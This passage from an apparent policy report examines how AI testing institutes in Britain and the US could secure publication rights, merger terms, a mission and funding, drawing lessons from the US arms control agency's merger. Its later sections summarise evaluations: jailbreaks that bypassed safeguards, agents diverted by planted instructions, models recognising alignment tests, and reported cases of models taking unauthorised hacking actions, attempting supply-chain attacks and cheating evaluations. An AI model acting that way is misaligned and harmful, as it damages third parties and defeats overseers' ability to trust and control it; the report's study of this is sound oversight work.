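The UK institute kept publishing through the same summer. In July, it and its American counterpart issued a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop cyber exploits or carry out offensive operations. The UK institute's comparison of open and closed models also named particular systems.

The British institute has no statutory basis and no legal duty to publish, so its openness depends on ministers' consent. Joint reports give both institutes some protection, since one can release a finding if the other's government becomes unwilling to. But publishing alone would be risky for the British institute, because Washington showed that autumn that it could interrupt access to new American models.

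### Writing a right to publish

An institute can have a right to publish under any of the four placements. ACDA's Act contained three useful models, although none was strong enough alone. It made public information one of the agency's main functions. It required a yearly report, but the Director had to send this to the President, who passed it to Congress. It also gave the public access to the results of research the agency paid for, and let the Director decide any exceptions. An institute's founders could apply that last rule to its evaluations, so that the institute normally publishes them and its head decides what to leave out.

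A general duty to test or report may not be enough. Congress gave the Pentagon's weapons-testing office responsibility for live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. Forty years later the Pentagon stopped the office's public reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The law for an AI institute should therefore require a public version of each report by a set deadline.

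Secret material can go in a separate annex. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which a group of senators sent in August, asked the administration to reply in this form and called for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" for testing. The public part of an evaluation could give the model's name, the kinds of test, the main scores and the limits of the method. The annex could hold the test questions and the techniques that produced dangerous answers. If a report reveals a flaw that the developer can fix, the institute could delay publication for a set period to give the developer time to do so.

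The hardest objection to publishing everything is that access before release is voluntary, and a developer that expects an embarrassing report may refuse it. The institute could end up testing only products that are already on sale. One answer is to agree the same terms with every developer before testing begins, including a chance to correct errors but no veto over publication. If some companies still refuse, the institute could test their models after release and state publicly that it had not seen them earlier.

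Ministers will sometimes have good reasons to block a report that the institute's head wants to publish. The law could allow this if the minister gives the reasons in writing to a legislative committee within, say, 30 days. Such a rule would have given Congress an explanation for the American halt of June 2026 by July, a month before Khanna asked for one, though it would not have prevented the halt.

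## Setting terms when the institute is merged into a department

A government that has decided to merge an institute into a department may still let the institute help write the terms. ACDA helped write the terms of its own merger in 1997 and 1998. Its negotiators won almost everything they considered essential, but most of it had stopped working within about ten years.

### Why the agency chose to bargain

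By the end of 1996 ACDA faced a hostile Senate chairman and had no defender in the White House, so Holum's advisers saw little to gain from a fight. But Holum still had some leverage to negotiate. The President would decide from a paper with several options, and Graham recalled that one would be to keep the agency independent. Holum could argue for that option if the State Department offered poor terms. Secretary of State Albright had long supported arms control and wanted to give the President a recommendation that both sides accepted, which gave her a reason to seek Holum's consent.

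ACDA's staff based their opening position on the Senate's 1961 version of their founding law, which would have put an independent arms control agency inside the State Department. Holum's executive assistant handled the detailed talks, and Holum and his senior colleagues took the hardest points to Albright, her deputy and the National Security Adviser.

The two sides agreed on the main terms by 18 April 1997, when the White House announced the merger. After that, Holum had much less to bargain with, and ACDA had trouble securing some of the terms. ACDA asked for a presidential directive recording the terms so that they would bind later administrations. The White House asked why the President's announcement wasn't enough, and the directive took another 14 months. Albright had also agreed to put all the department's arms control work under one official. Her European bureau refused to hand over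 talks on the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, because they were closely tied to NATO's enlargement. The bureau kept the lead on those talks, under that official's general authority, until a review due in 1999.

### What the agency obtained

The most important safeguard concerned the under secretary of state who would take over from ACDA's Director and serve as Senior Adviser to the President on arms control. ACDA wanted this official to attend every National Security Council meeting on the subject and to have a vote separate from the Secretary of State's. The under secretary's objection alone would then be enough to send a dispute to the President.

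Holum wrote that the State Department's negotiators found it "shocking, if not laughable" that a subordinate might take a disagreement with the Secretary to the President. He raised the matter with Albright in a car on the way to a White House meeting, telling her that settling this last issue would make the reorganisation a friendly merger rather than a hostile takeover. At the meeting they took opposite sides. On the way back, Albright said this had worked well and accepted the plan.

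The under secretary also needed the right to write to the President, which no State Department official except the Secretary had. Under the compromise, the under secretary would send a memorandum through the Secretary, who had to forward it but could add comments. The White House's April 1997 plan, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, included the right to communicate through the Secretary. The weakness of this arrangement was that the Secretary had to deliver objections to the Secretary's own policy.

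Clinton issued the directive, PDD/NSC-65, on 23 June 1998. It said the under secretary "shall be invited to attend" all Council meetings on arms control and the spread of weapons, as well as such meetings of the two committees of senior officials that prepare the Council's decisions. It also gave the State Department the chair of the interagency groups on the spread of weapons. ACDA had wanted the chair of the arms control group too, but the Council's staff kept it and agreed to call a meeting whenever the department asked. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Affairs Reorganization*, the directive amended one that Clinton had issued on his first day in office. A later president could replace both directives without anyone else's approval.

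The version Congress enacted that October was weaker. Under the U.S. Code's *Organization of Department of State* (2020), the under secretary "may attend and participate" in Council meetings, subject to the President's direction. The provision does not require anyone to invite the under secretary, and it does not mention a separate vote or memoranda to the President. The same section lets the Secretary exercise almost any authority that the law gives to another department official, so a duty Congress assigns to a named official is less independent of the Secretary than it appears.

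By contrast, the safeguard for verification began as a weak promise and became a fairly strong law. ACDA had kept its verification staff in a separate bureau for 16 years, which helped them judge independently whether countries were keeping their agreements. The State Department would not accept another bureau, so ACDA settled for an office attached to the under secretary. Members of Congress wanted more, and in November 1999 they passed a law requiring an assistant secretary for verification and compliance. The U.S. Code's *Assistant Secretary of State for Verification and Compliance* gives this official a place in interagency groups whose work bears directly on verification, unless a superior already sits on them. The President can waive that right on national security grounds, and some other senior officials can do so for especially secret material, but each waiver must go to Congress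 in writing, a kind of warning that none of the other safeguards provided.

ACDA also wanted a separate legal office for the under secretary but did not get one. Instead, its general counsel became an associate legal adviser in the State Department who worked only on arms control and the spread of weapons. The under secretary could use this lawyer's advice even when the department's chief lawyer disagreed.

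| Safeguard | What it rested on | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Under secretary as adviser to the President, with permission to attend the Council | Law | Still in the U.S. Code in 2020 |
| Invitation to every relevant Council meeting | Presidential directive | On the State Department's books in 2004, later fell out of use |
| Separate vote, and memoranda through the Secretary | Agreement between Albright and Holum | Fell out of use |
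| Chair of the groups on the spread of weapons | Presidential directive | Still with the State Department in 2004 |
| Separate verification staff | Merger plan, then law | Larger bureau in 2005, combined with negotiation by 2013 |
| Dedicated legal adviser | Merger plan | No substitute for ACDA's old legal office, which Holum thought lost for good by 2013 |

### The new structure under Clinton and Bush

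The new arrangement ran for about 20 months under Clinton. It began without an under secretary because the Senate had not yet confirmed Holum, who became only a senior adviser to Albright on 1 April 1999. The need for Senate confirmation had also helped push ACDA into the merger.

The merger would also mean that fewer objections reached the President, even if everyone kept to the agreement. Holum told reporters on the eve of the merger that opposing the Secretary would now be "a bigger step", according to the USIS Washington File's *Holum on State, ACDA Integration, March 31* (1999). ACDA had given its own view almost automatically, but he expected the under secretary to save dissent for important issues. He thought the process worked well under Albright, who liked to hear the arms control view.

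In 2001 President George W. Bush gave the under secretary's job to John Bolton, who disliked formal arms control. In October 2004 the State Department's web page *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security* still described Bolton as Senior Adviser to the President, with a place at National Security Council meetings and the right to communicate with him through the Secretary of State. ACDA's negotiators had secured this access for whoever held the office, but had no say in who was appointed.

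Three bureaus under Bolton now shared ACDA's old work and quarrelled over it. The department's inspectors examined them on the merger's fifth anniversary. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *The Bureau of Arms Control* (2004) described a meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year at which Bolton, three assistant secretaries and an ambassador all spoke for the United States, so other delegations had to work out who was in charge. The department's manual still had no agreed description of what each bureau did. The inspectors called the arms control bureau's mission "withering" and found that some of its staff were embarrassed by how little they had to do. A small group of senior officials had negotiated the only new nuclear treaty since the merger, which was three pages long.

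The inspectors blamed the structure and recommended combining the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, but Dean Rust, who had worked in the nonproliferation bureau, blamed the leadership. In the Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok*, he wrote that the other two bureaus had deliberately intruded on his bureau's work, and that Bolton had encouraged them because the bureau sometimes disagreed with him. Any senior official could have set clear boundaries. Rust had a personal stake, but the inspectors' own evidence partly supports him, since a manual entry would have been easier than a new bureau. His account also shows how much the merger terms depended on the under secretary's goodwill.

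Secretary of State Colin Powell first planned to combine the bureaus by notifying Congress of a transfer of funds. He would have needed no further approval unless a senior member of one of the relevant committees objected. According to Holum's *Arms Control Reorganization, Then and Now*, David Obey, the senior Democrat on the House committee that controls spending, learned of the plan and promised to resist it. Powell held off, and Albright and Holum then wrote to the committees' leaders to ask that any merger go through the full legislative process.

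Condoleezza Rice, Powell's successor, announced the State Department reorganisation on 29 July 2005. The Arms Control Association's *State Department Reorganization Advances* reported that lawmakers held it up while they reviewed it, but Rust recalled that the consultations produced only one change. The consultations ended on 12 September, and the department opened the new bureau the next day. Three of its offices had no employees. Graham believed that altering the 1998 reorganisation plan required another law, but if he was right, nobody enforced that requirement.

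The Government Accountability Office reviewed the episode in 2009 and, by Holum's account, concluded that senior officials had designed the reorganisation with little or no input from the people doing the work. Holum thought the result made sense only on paper. For example, the new offices grouped tasks by type of weapon, although pressuring one country over its biological weapons has little in common with negotiating a worldwide ban.

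The verification bureau escaped the 2005 merger. The inspectors had wanted to turn it into a small specialised unit, which they noted would need action by Congress, but Rice enlarged it instead. Rust called the legal obstacle "a red herring", because the department could have narrowed the bureau's role without breaking the law. Holum suspected that conservatives in Congress were protecting it. Both points suggest that the law protected the bureau mainly because the bureau had supporters who would have noticed a change.

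Even this protection weakened. By 2013 the department had combined verification with negotiation, so the most senior official who worked only on verification was a deputy assistant secretary. Negotiators want to close a deal, but verifiers sometimes have to tell them that compliance with it couldn't be checked. Now the same assistant secretary often made the decisions on both negotiation and verification. The law had made verification the assistant secretary's "principal responsibility", so the job could include other responsibilities.

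### The nuclear agreement with India

The best-known test of what the government lost is the civilian nuclear trade agreement that the United States negotiated with India between 2005 and 2007. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Experts in the State Department argued that the deal would make the treaty look like a tool that Washington used against adversaries but not against friends. The department wanted closer relations with India, and the experts lost the argument, with no way to reach the President except through the department.

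ACDA had once won a similar argument about Pakistan. American law made aid to Pakistan depend on a presidential certificate about its nuclear programme, and ACDA argued that the President could no longer honestly sign one. Holum told reporters in 1999 that the State Department resisted but the first President Bush agreed with ACDA. The comparison favours an independent agency, but the aid law forced the President to take a position on Pakistan, while the second President Bush faced no such deadline to hear the case against the Indian agreement.

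Holum concedes that the agreement "almost certainly would have been approved" even if its critics had reached the White House. He thinks they might have improved it, perhaps by getting India to commit to eventually giving up its nuclear weapons. That seems optimistic, since India had refused for decades to join the treaty. The deal is also a poor test of formal access because of how it began. The Arms Control Association's *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide*, a review of a book on the agreement, describes how a few senior policymakers kept months of negotiations secret from the rest of the government. Officials can't object to negotiations they haven't heard about, and a president can keep a subject out of Council meetings.

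### Independence or influence within the department

In *Organizing for Arms Control*, a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, Ratz (2013) used case studies and wide-ranging interviews to assess what the country lost when ACDA was merged into the State Department. He concluded that the merger had weakened the government's analysis and decision-making on arms control, and he recommended reviving an independent, specialised agency. In a passage that Holum quotes, Ratz wrote that it was "virtually impossible" for the top arms control official to give the President a view that contradicted the Secretary of State's. He also found that the department was struggling to keep technical experts.

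The finding on access is the stronger part of the study, because officials who took part in policy disputes can say whether they were able to bypass the Secretary. It also fits the 1997 warning in the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam* that abolishing ACDA would narrow the choices put before presidents. Interviews are less useful for judging whether policy would have turned out better if ACDA had survived, because much else changed after 1999, including the president's views and the amount of negotiating to be done.

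Schwartz and Wier (2025), both former deputy assistant secretaries of state, put less weight on structure. In their Carnegie Endowment analysis, *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, they defended a proposal to merge the State Department's arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, which by then were separate again. They argued that Russia's and China's lack of interest was the real barrier to agreements, and that funding and support for the staff would matter much more than the number of bureaus.

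Schwartz and Wier give evidence that the under secretary was weak inside the department. In fiscal year 2024 the under secretary had the smallest personal staff of any policy under secretary, and the next smallest was almost 50 per cent larger. Administrations of both parties had given important negotiations to special envoys, who sometimes ignored the under secretary's experts. Schwartz and Wier think a stronger under secretary might have prevented the Biden administration from lifting export restrictions on three Indian nuclear organisations in its last days. They welcomed a plan to add counterterrorism and law enforcement to the job, because controlling more programmes and money would give the under secretary more influence.

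The Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* reports that current and former officials were less hopeful, expecting the merger to leave fewer senior people with less time for arms control. An under secretary who also handles drug cartels and terrorism may have more influence overall, but not necessarily on nuclear weapons policy.

Schwartz and Wier are probably right that money and standing decide most disputes inside a department. Few disagreements reach a president, and an official with staff and programmes can settle many earlier. But their remedy doesn't help an official who loses to the Secretary, which is the problem Ratz identified. A weak institute needs resources for ordinary disputes and also a route outside the department for the rare dispute that matters most.

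### Terms an AI institute could seek

Both AI institutes already belong to larger bodies, so a merger would mean that an institute either becomes one team among many in its current parent body or moves into another department that has its own testers. The terms below are inferences from ACDA's experience, and nobody has tried them as a set.

| Term | How to enforce it | The ACDA failure it addresses |
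|---|---|---|
| Publish every term before the transfer | The merger takes effect only after publication | The directive came 14 months after the announcement, and the European talks stayed outside the deal |
| Write down who tests, who negotiates access and who publishes | An outside auditor checks after a year | The bureaus still had no agreed duties after five years |
| Send major findings to the head of government within a fixed time, with any comments from the minister | A law, and a yearly count of late or missing reports to a legislative committee | The right to send memoranda depended on the Secretary and faded out of public view |
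| Give the institute a seat when officials discuss testing or releasing models | A law requiring written notice to the legislature of each exclusion | The law on Council meetings said only "may attend" |
| Keep the head of testing out of negotiations with developers | A law making testing that official's only job | One assistant secretary came to handle both verification and negotiation |
| Require a staffing plan and a waiting period before any later reorganisation | The legislature withholds money until the period ends | The 2005 bureau opened the day after consultations ended, with empty offices |

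Publishing the terms before the merger is announced matters most for the institute's bargaining position, because its head can refuse to endorse the merger only until then. If a minister is in a hurry, as Clinton was in April 1997, the institute could ask for a short list of terms in the announcement and a later transfer date.

Separating testers from negotiators may be the least obvious term. An official trying to secure early access to a company's next model has a reason to soften the report on its current one. Keeping the jobs apart would slow some decisions, and a small institute might struggle to fill both posts. The two officials could share staff as long as the head of testing signed the results.

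The means of enforcement would have to differ between the two countries. Congress can attach conditions to money, and Obey's objection shows that even one well-placed member can delay a reorganisation. Such conditions would do little to constrain a British government with a majority, so the institute there could ask that ministers be required to explain an exclusion or a late report in writing to a parliamentary committee. This would embarrass a minister but would not stop a determined one.

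None of these terms would have kept Bolton out of office. Congress requires professional qualifications for a few State Department officials, including those who run personnel and diplomatic security, and it could do the same for the head of an AI institute. This would exclude people who don't understand the tests, but a qualified opponent of the institute's work could still get the job.

An institute could also propose sharing services instead of merging. Holum suggested this for a revived ACDA, which would use the State Department's administrative staff but have protected funding and its own relations with Congress. The department would get most of the available savings, and the institute would keep its own head. If a minister insists on a full merger and will grant only one term, the institute should probably ask for written notice whenever it is excluded. Congress has already accepted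 the idea for verification, and a minister would have to do nothing unless someone shut the institute out.

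## Writing the mission: safety, security and competitiveness

An institute can keep its staff and its access to leaders and still stop work on the risks its founders wanted it to study. In 2025 Britain rewrote its institute's mission to replace "safety" with "security", and the United States rewrote its own to replace "safety" with "standards and innovation". AI security usually means protection against people who intend harm, such as hackers and terrorists. AI safety normally also covers accidents, harm to society and models that act against their users' wishes. The new wording could therefore have meant a large cut in the institutes' work or hardly any change.

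### What the 2025 texts changed

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the job of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". It listed four areas for early testing: abilities that criminals or weapon-makers could misuse, effects on society (including bias and damage to democracy), the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of control, in which people can no longer restrain a system.

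Peter Kyle's press release of February 2025 was narrower. It listed weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Free speech had not been one of the four areas, so the main topic dropped was bias. The release also left out loss of control, but Kyle (2025) included it ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He added that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. One of these was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI.

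The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American institute's strategy in May 2024, along with its two starting principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first director also wanted to work on watermarking, which helps people tell AI-made content from real content. Howard Lutnick's statement of June 2025 gave the institute six tasks, none of which mentions watermarking or contains the word "safety".

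| | Kept in 2025 | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Tests for weapons and hacking risks; loss of control, in Kyle's letter | Criminal misuse team; a larger role for defence and security partners | Bias, which Kyle left to other programmes |
| US institute | Guidelines; voluntary agreements with developers; tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks | Studies of foreign AI and international competition; a role as industry's main point of contact; opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation | Safety as a stated aim; watermarking |

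Lutnick wanted the institute to assess the abilities of both American and adversary systems, but he mentioned back doors and "other covert, malicious behavior" only when discussing adversaries' systems. He also told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", which protects it from the charge of speculation. The British founders had been more willing to speculate. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, used her foreword to the 2023 paper to quote the mathematician I. J. Good's advice that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

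### American tests before and after

The American institute was already doing mostly security work under its old name. In November 2024 it and its British counterpart published NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Before the model's release, they had tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. The model solved 32.5 per cent of the 40 public hacking challenges the American testers gave it, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards, and most of them worked. The US government had published an unflattering result about a named American product, although the testers added that other models had shown the same weakness.

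A month later the two institutes published NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The model solved 45 per cent of the same 40 challenges, including three in cryptography that no comparison model had solved. Experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped with the hacking tests, and health and homeland security officials helped with the biology tests. The institutes did not report on bias or other social effects in either exercise.

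The best-known American evaluation after the renaming was NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Much of this was ordinary security testing. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

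The rest of the evaluation reflected the new interest in competition. The institute compared prices, tracked downloads and measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". The tests may have been sound, but the announcement gave customers abroad a reason to doubt them.

The institute's later reports on Chinese models were more measured. NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) without a boastful statement from a minister. In it, the institute judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out, with overall abilities similar to those of an American model released six months earlier. The testers found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other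 open Chinese models.

The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking, and its most worrying figures were for other companies' models. One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the target, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which remain on in the public versions, to measure their full ability.

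The American institute was therefore still measuring dangerous abilities in American models, but it published the results only as a yardstick for Chinese ones.

The institute also kept looking privately for flaws in American products. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that its work with NIST had helped uncover two unknown weaknesses in its systems. According to CyberScoop, an attacker could have used them to control the computer that an AI agent was working on and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers had at first considered the weaknesses "useless" to an attacker. The work was valuable, but the public heard about it from the company whose product had the flaws. The 2025 mission seems to have changed what the institute published about American companies more than what it tested.

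### Did the British work change?

Kyle promised that the British institute's work "won't change". *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune on the day of the announcement, reported that the institute would no longer watch for risks to society and no longer appeared to be focusing on AI that escapes human control. The AI Security Institute's blog, which lists its work from February 2024 to October 2026, is a fairly good test of both claims.

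The institute's research on loss of control grew. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself without human help. That November it described tests of three Anthropic models, one of them unreleased, for signs that they would act against their developers' intentions. By February 2026 a programme it runs had chosen 60 outside research projects on how to make AI systems follow human intentions, with £27 million in total funding.

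A model that recognises such a test may behave well only during the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes an attempt to address this with realistic simulations. None of the models could reliably tell the simulations from records of real use. The researchers then varied the situation, for example by changing how much freedom the model had or by threatening to replace it. They still listed the models' awareness of being tested as a limitation.

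The institute also expanded its work on misuse. It studied how much AI models could help people commit three kinds of fraud and cybercrime, and set out a plan to prevent AI-generated child abuse images. Both projects fit the focus of the criminal misuse team that Kyle had added.

Much of the research on society continued too. The institute published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters in September 2025, and its large persuasion study appeared in the journal *Science* that December. Those projects may have been left over from before the renaming, but that is a harder explanation for the work it published in 2026 on AI's effect on office productivity, on models that flatter their users, and on whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing, had separate chapters on loss of control and effects on society.

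Bias is the exception, as the blog lists no post devoted to it before or after the renaming. The blog isn't a complete record, and Meyer points out that the institute had invited grant applications on subjects such as bias in transport and emergency services. Still, the government seems to have dropped a promise of future work more than active research.

Kyle was mostly right about the institute's research but wrong about its remit. The research may have changed so little partly because the institute kept a broad description of its purpose. After the renaming, the AI Security Institute's website still gave its mission as "equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which covers both flattery and nerve agents. That leaves the societal research vulnerable, because a minister who disliked it could cite the 2025 press release to argue that it was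 never part of the institute's job.

### How a security mission can protect an institute

Politicians who disagree about most other things can agree that the government should know whether an AI model helps people make weapons. In June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put "Security" in the American institute's name. A year earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had defended Lutnick's changes. Its president, Brad Carson, called them "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and a sign of bipartisan support, as quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He added that lawmakers still had to give the institute enough resources and authority.

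Security work is also hard for anyone else to do. A university can study whether a chatbot gives biased career advice, but it usually can't check a model's advice on nerve agents against classified research. The British founders wrote in 2023 that only governments could run tests that required "very sensitive knowledge". An institute that runs such tests has a good answer to critics who want to close it and leave the work to companies or academics. John Tierney's case against ACDA, by contrast, was partly that existing departments could take over most of its work.

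Finally, a security mission gives the institute users inside government. The British institute provides its crime research to the Home Office (the interior ministry) and advises on cyber defence with the National Cyber Security Centre. Officials who need further results have a reason to object if a minister proposes ending the work. Research on broad social effects could interest many readers, but often no department needs it.

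These are good arguments for doing security work, but weaker ones for removing "safety" from the name or mission. The National Security Agency helped the American institute in 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. In 2026, the British institute was expanding its partnership with Australia's, which had "safety" in its name. The new name probably mattered most in Washington, where a new administration disliked the old name and might otherwise have closed the institute. Labour had already kept the British institute for seven months before renaming it.

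### What a security mission can push out

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Fortune that the British change "risks leaving a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He argued that AI systems already discriminate against people and that it was unclear who would now deal with this. Kyle's letter gave only a partial answer. Funding ways to reduce discrimination is useful, but it doesn't show ministers whether the newest models discriminate, which they need to know before millions of people start using them.

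The government could reply that a small institute has to choose, and that outside researchers can test for bias without secret information. Bias and free speech are also among the most partisan subjects in AI policy, so dropping them may have protected the rest of the institute's work. I. J. Good's speculative idea of an intelligence explosion had fewer political opponents. But dropping one subject can lead to dropping others, because studies of persuasion and of what chatbots tell voters could easily become just as partisan.

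A second drawback is less candour about domestic companies. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, called the renaming of the American institute a pivot away from public accountability and towards a vision that put "global competitiveness above all". "Above all" goes too far, since the institute kept testing for dangerous abilities and finding flaws in American products. But its published work on particular models fits his description fairly well. A mission that names foreign adversaries gives officials an easy reason to publish findings about foreign products, but no similar reason to publish findings about domestic ones.

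The 2026 incidents exposed another gap. On 4 August the British institute disclosed that, during its hacking tests, OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations without being told to. The institute described this as part of "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). In September the institute also reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

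Those findings concern hacking, so they belong in any security mission. But security agencies normally look for a person with a motive, and in this case there wasn't one. Lutnick's text would direct American testers to look for covert, malicious behaviour in a Chinese model, but it has no equivalent instruction for GPT-6 Astra. It leaves whoever runs the institute to decide whether to do such work, and the American institute has published research on models that cheat in evaluations.

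Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research body often critical of AI companies. She welcomed the possibility that the British institute would investigate the dangers of using advanced AI in defence. But she feared that "under the banner of security" it would apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and approve systems before they were ready. She argued that military AI could itself weaken national security, because attackers can exploit flaws in the models and extract sensitive data from them. She wanted evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

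Her last point was well timed, because the press release that renamed the institute also announced a UK government agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of its models in public services. Another unit negotiated that agreement, but the AI Security Institute noted in its review of 2025 that the government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all included commitments to work with the institute. These commitments are useful because the institute can't compel anyone to hand over a model. But the agreements also give ministers something to lose if one of the institute's reports upsets a company.

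So far the British institute has not obviously been lenient with its partners. In December 2025 it reported weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). In October 2026 it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack during the institute's tests. Khlaaf's concern about military systems is harder to assess, because the most important results would probably be secret.

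### When the text stays and the work drifts

ACDA's mission stayed in law for 38 years while presidents neglected it and some of the agency's own Directors opposed it. In Britain, by contrast, ministers rewrote the AI Security Institute's mission in 2025, and its researchers carried on much as before.

The parallel is limited because ACDA mainly produced advice, while a testing institute produces test results. A Director who disliked treaties could reverse ACDA's advice simply by giving his honest opinion. The head of a testing institute has less influence over how a model scores, but can still decide which models to test and which questions to ask. A hostile head could, for example, stop testing for loss of control without falsifying any results.

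Because ACDA's mission was written into law, its defenders in Congress at least had something to cite when they complained. Birtwistle had much less to cite in 2025, because the British institute's founding mission was set out in a policy paper from a government that had since lost an election.

### Drafting the mandate

The founders of an institute must first choose whether to define its mission as a broad purpose or a list of risks. A broad purpose lets staff change their work as AI changes. The British founders allowed their institute to "adjust its activities" within its main mission, which probably made it easier to expand the research on loss of control. But it is hard to prove that anyone has neglected a broad purpose. A list makes neglect easier to show, though a hostile minister can treat anything missing from it as forbidden.

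The law could set the purpose broadly and require the institute's head to publish a list of current priorities each year. The purpose might read: "The institute shall test the most capable AI models, whatever their country of origin, for serious risks to the public, including risks from misuse, from accidents and from the behaviour of the models themselves." Most of this should be acceptable to a government that prefers to talk about security. In his letter, Kyle already told the British institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and accepted that models could be dangerous without a malicious user.

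That sentence leaves open whether discrimination counts as a serious risk. Founders should settle this in the text, because otherwise a minister will settle it later. If they leave discrimination out, they should name the body that will test for it.

They should also be careful with words like "demonstrable". Before 2026, few people could have pointed to a model that attacked real organisations on its own initiative, so a cautious official might have refused to fund research on that risk. The law could let the institute study risks that nobody has yet demonstrated and require it to explain how strong the evidence is for each one.

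The mandate also needs a core duty that ministers can't trade away. A testing institute's core duty should be to examine leading domestic and foreign models by the same methods and report on both in the same form. The 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are useful examples because the testers compared each model with its rivals and included results its developer might not have liked. A legislature could require at least one such report a year on the leading domestic models. If a developer refused early access, the institute could meet the requirement by testing the public version.

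Promoting a country's AI industry should be the job of a different office. The sixth task Lutnick gave the institute was to guard against foreign regulation of American technology and ensure American "dominance" of international standards. A government is entitled to pursue those aims, but the officials who pursue them shouldn't also decide whether an American model is safe to sell abroad. The Commerce Department could give the task to trade officials and ask the institute only for technical advice. Ministers could still welcome a favourable result in a separate statement after the institute publishes its report.

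Separating an institute from industry promotion makes it harder to win political support. Lutnick had a political use for the institute in 2025, which may have helped save it. Its role as industry's point of contact also won it support from companies. A founder can keep that role, since answering developers' questions and arranging tests is different from helping them sell. But an institute with no part in promotion will also need support from elsewhere, especially from the departments that use its results.

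Ministers will want to add tasks, and some will be worth adding. Kyle's criminal misuse team fitted the British institute's original interest in misuse and had a clear partner in the Home Office. A sensible rule would let a minister add a task by published letter if it falls within the institute's legal purpose. The letter would name the user, the staff who will do the work and any existing work it will slow down. A task outside the purpose would need a new law. In an emergency, the minister could assign a task without meeting these conditions, but it would lapse after six months.

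The same rule should apply when a minister removes a task. Kyle did part of this when he told Onwurah which programmes would deal with bias, but he gave no commitment from them to do the particular work the institute was giving up. A minister should have to publish that commitment before the institute stops the work.

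## Securing money, technical staff and political supporters

Testing every leading model by the same methods each year is expensive. An institute needs computing power as well as specialists, and the specialists could earn far more at the companies whose models they test. The institute also has to keep persuading politicians to fund it, even though they may have turned to other issues.

### The budgets on one scale

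Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call, though a separate appropriations law would still have to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew an amendment that would have raised this annual amount to $100 million.

The British institute has much more money than the American one. DSIT, the science and technology department that housed it until July, planned for it to spend £60 million on research and development in 2026–27 (DSIT 2026). That is about $80 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The figure is consistent with the ABC News story's estimate that the American budget is about one-eighth of the British one.

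| Body and year | Budget | Rough value in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| ACDA, fiscal 1974 | About $8 million | $55 million |
| ACDA, 1984 (authorised) | $20.9 million | $65 million |
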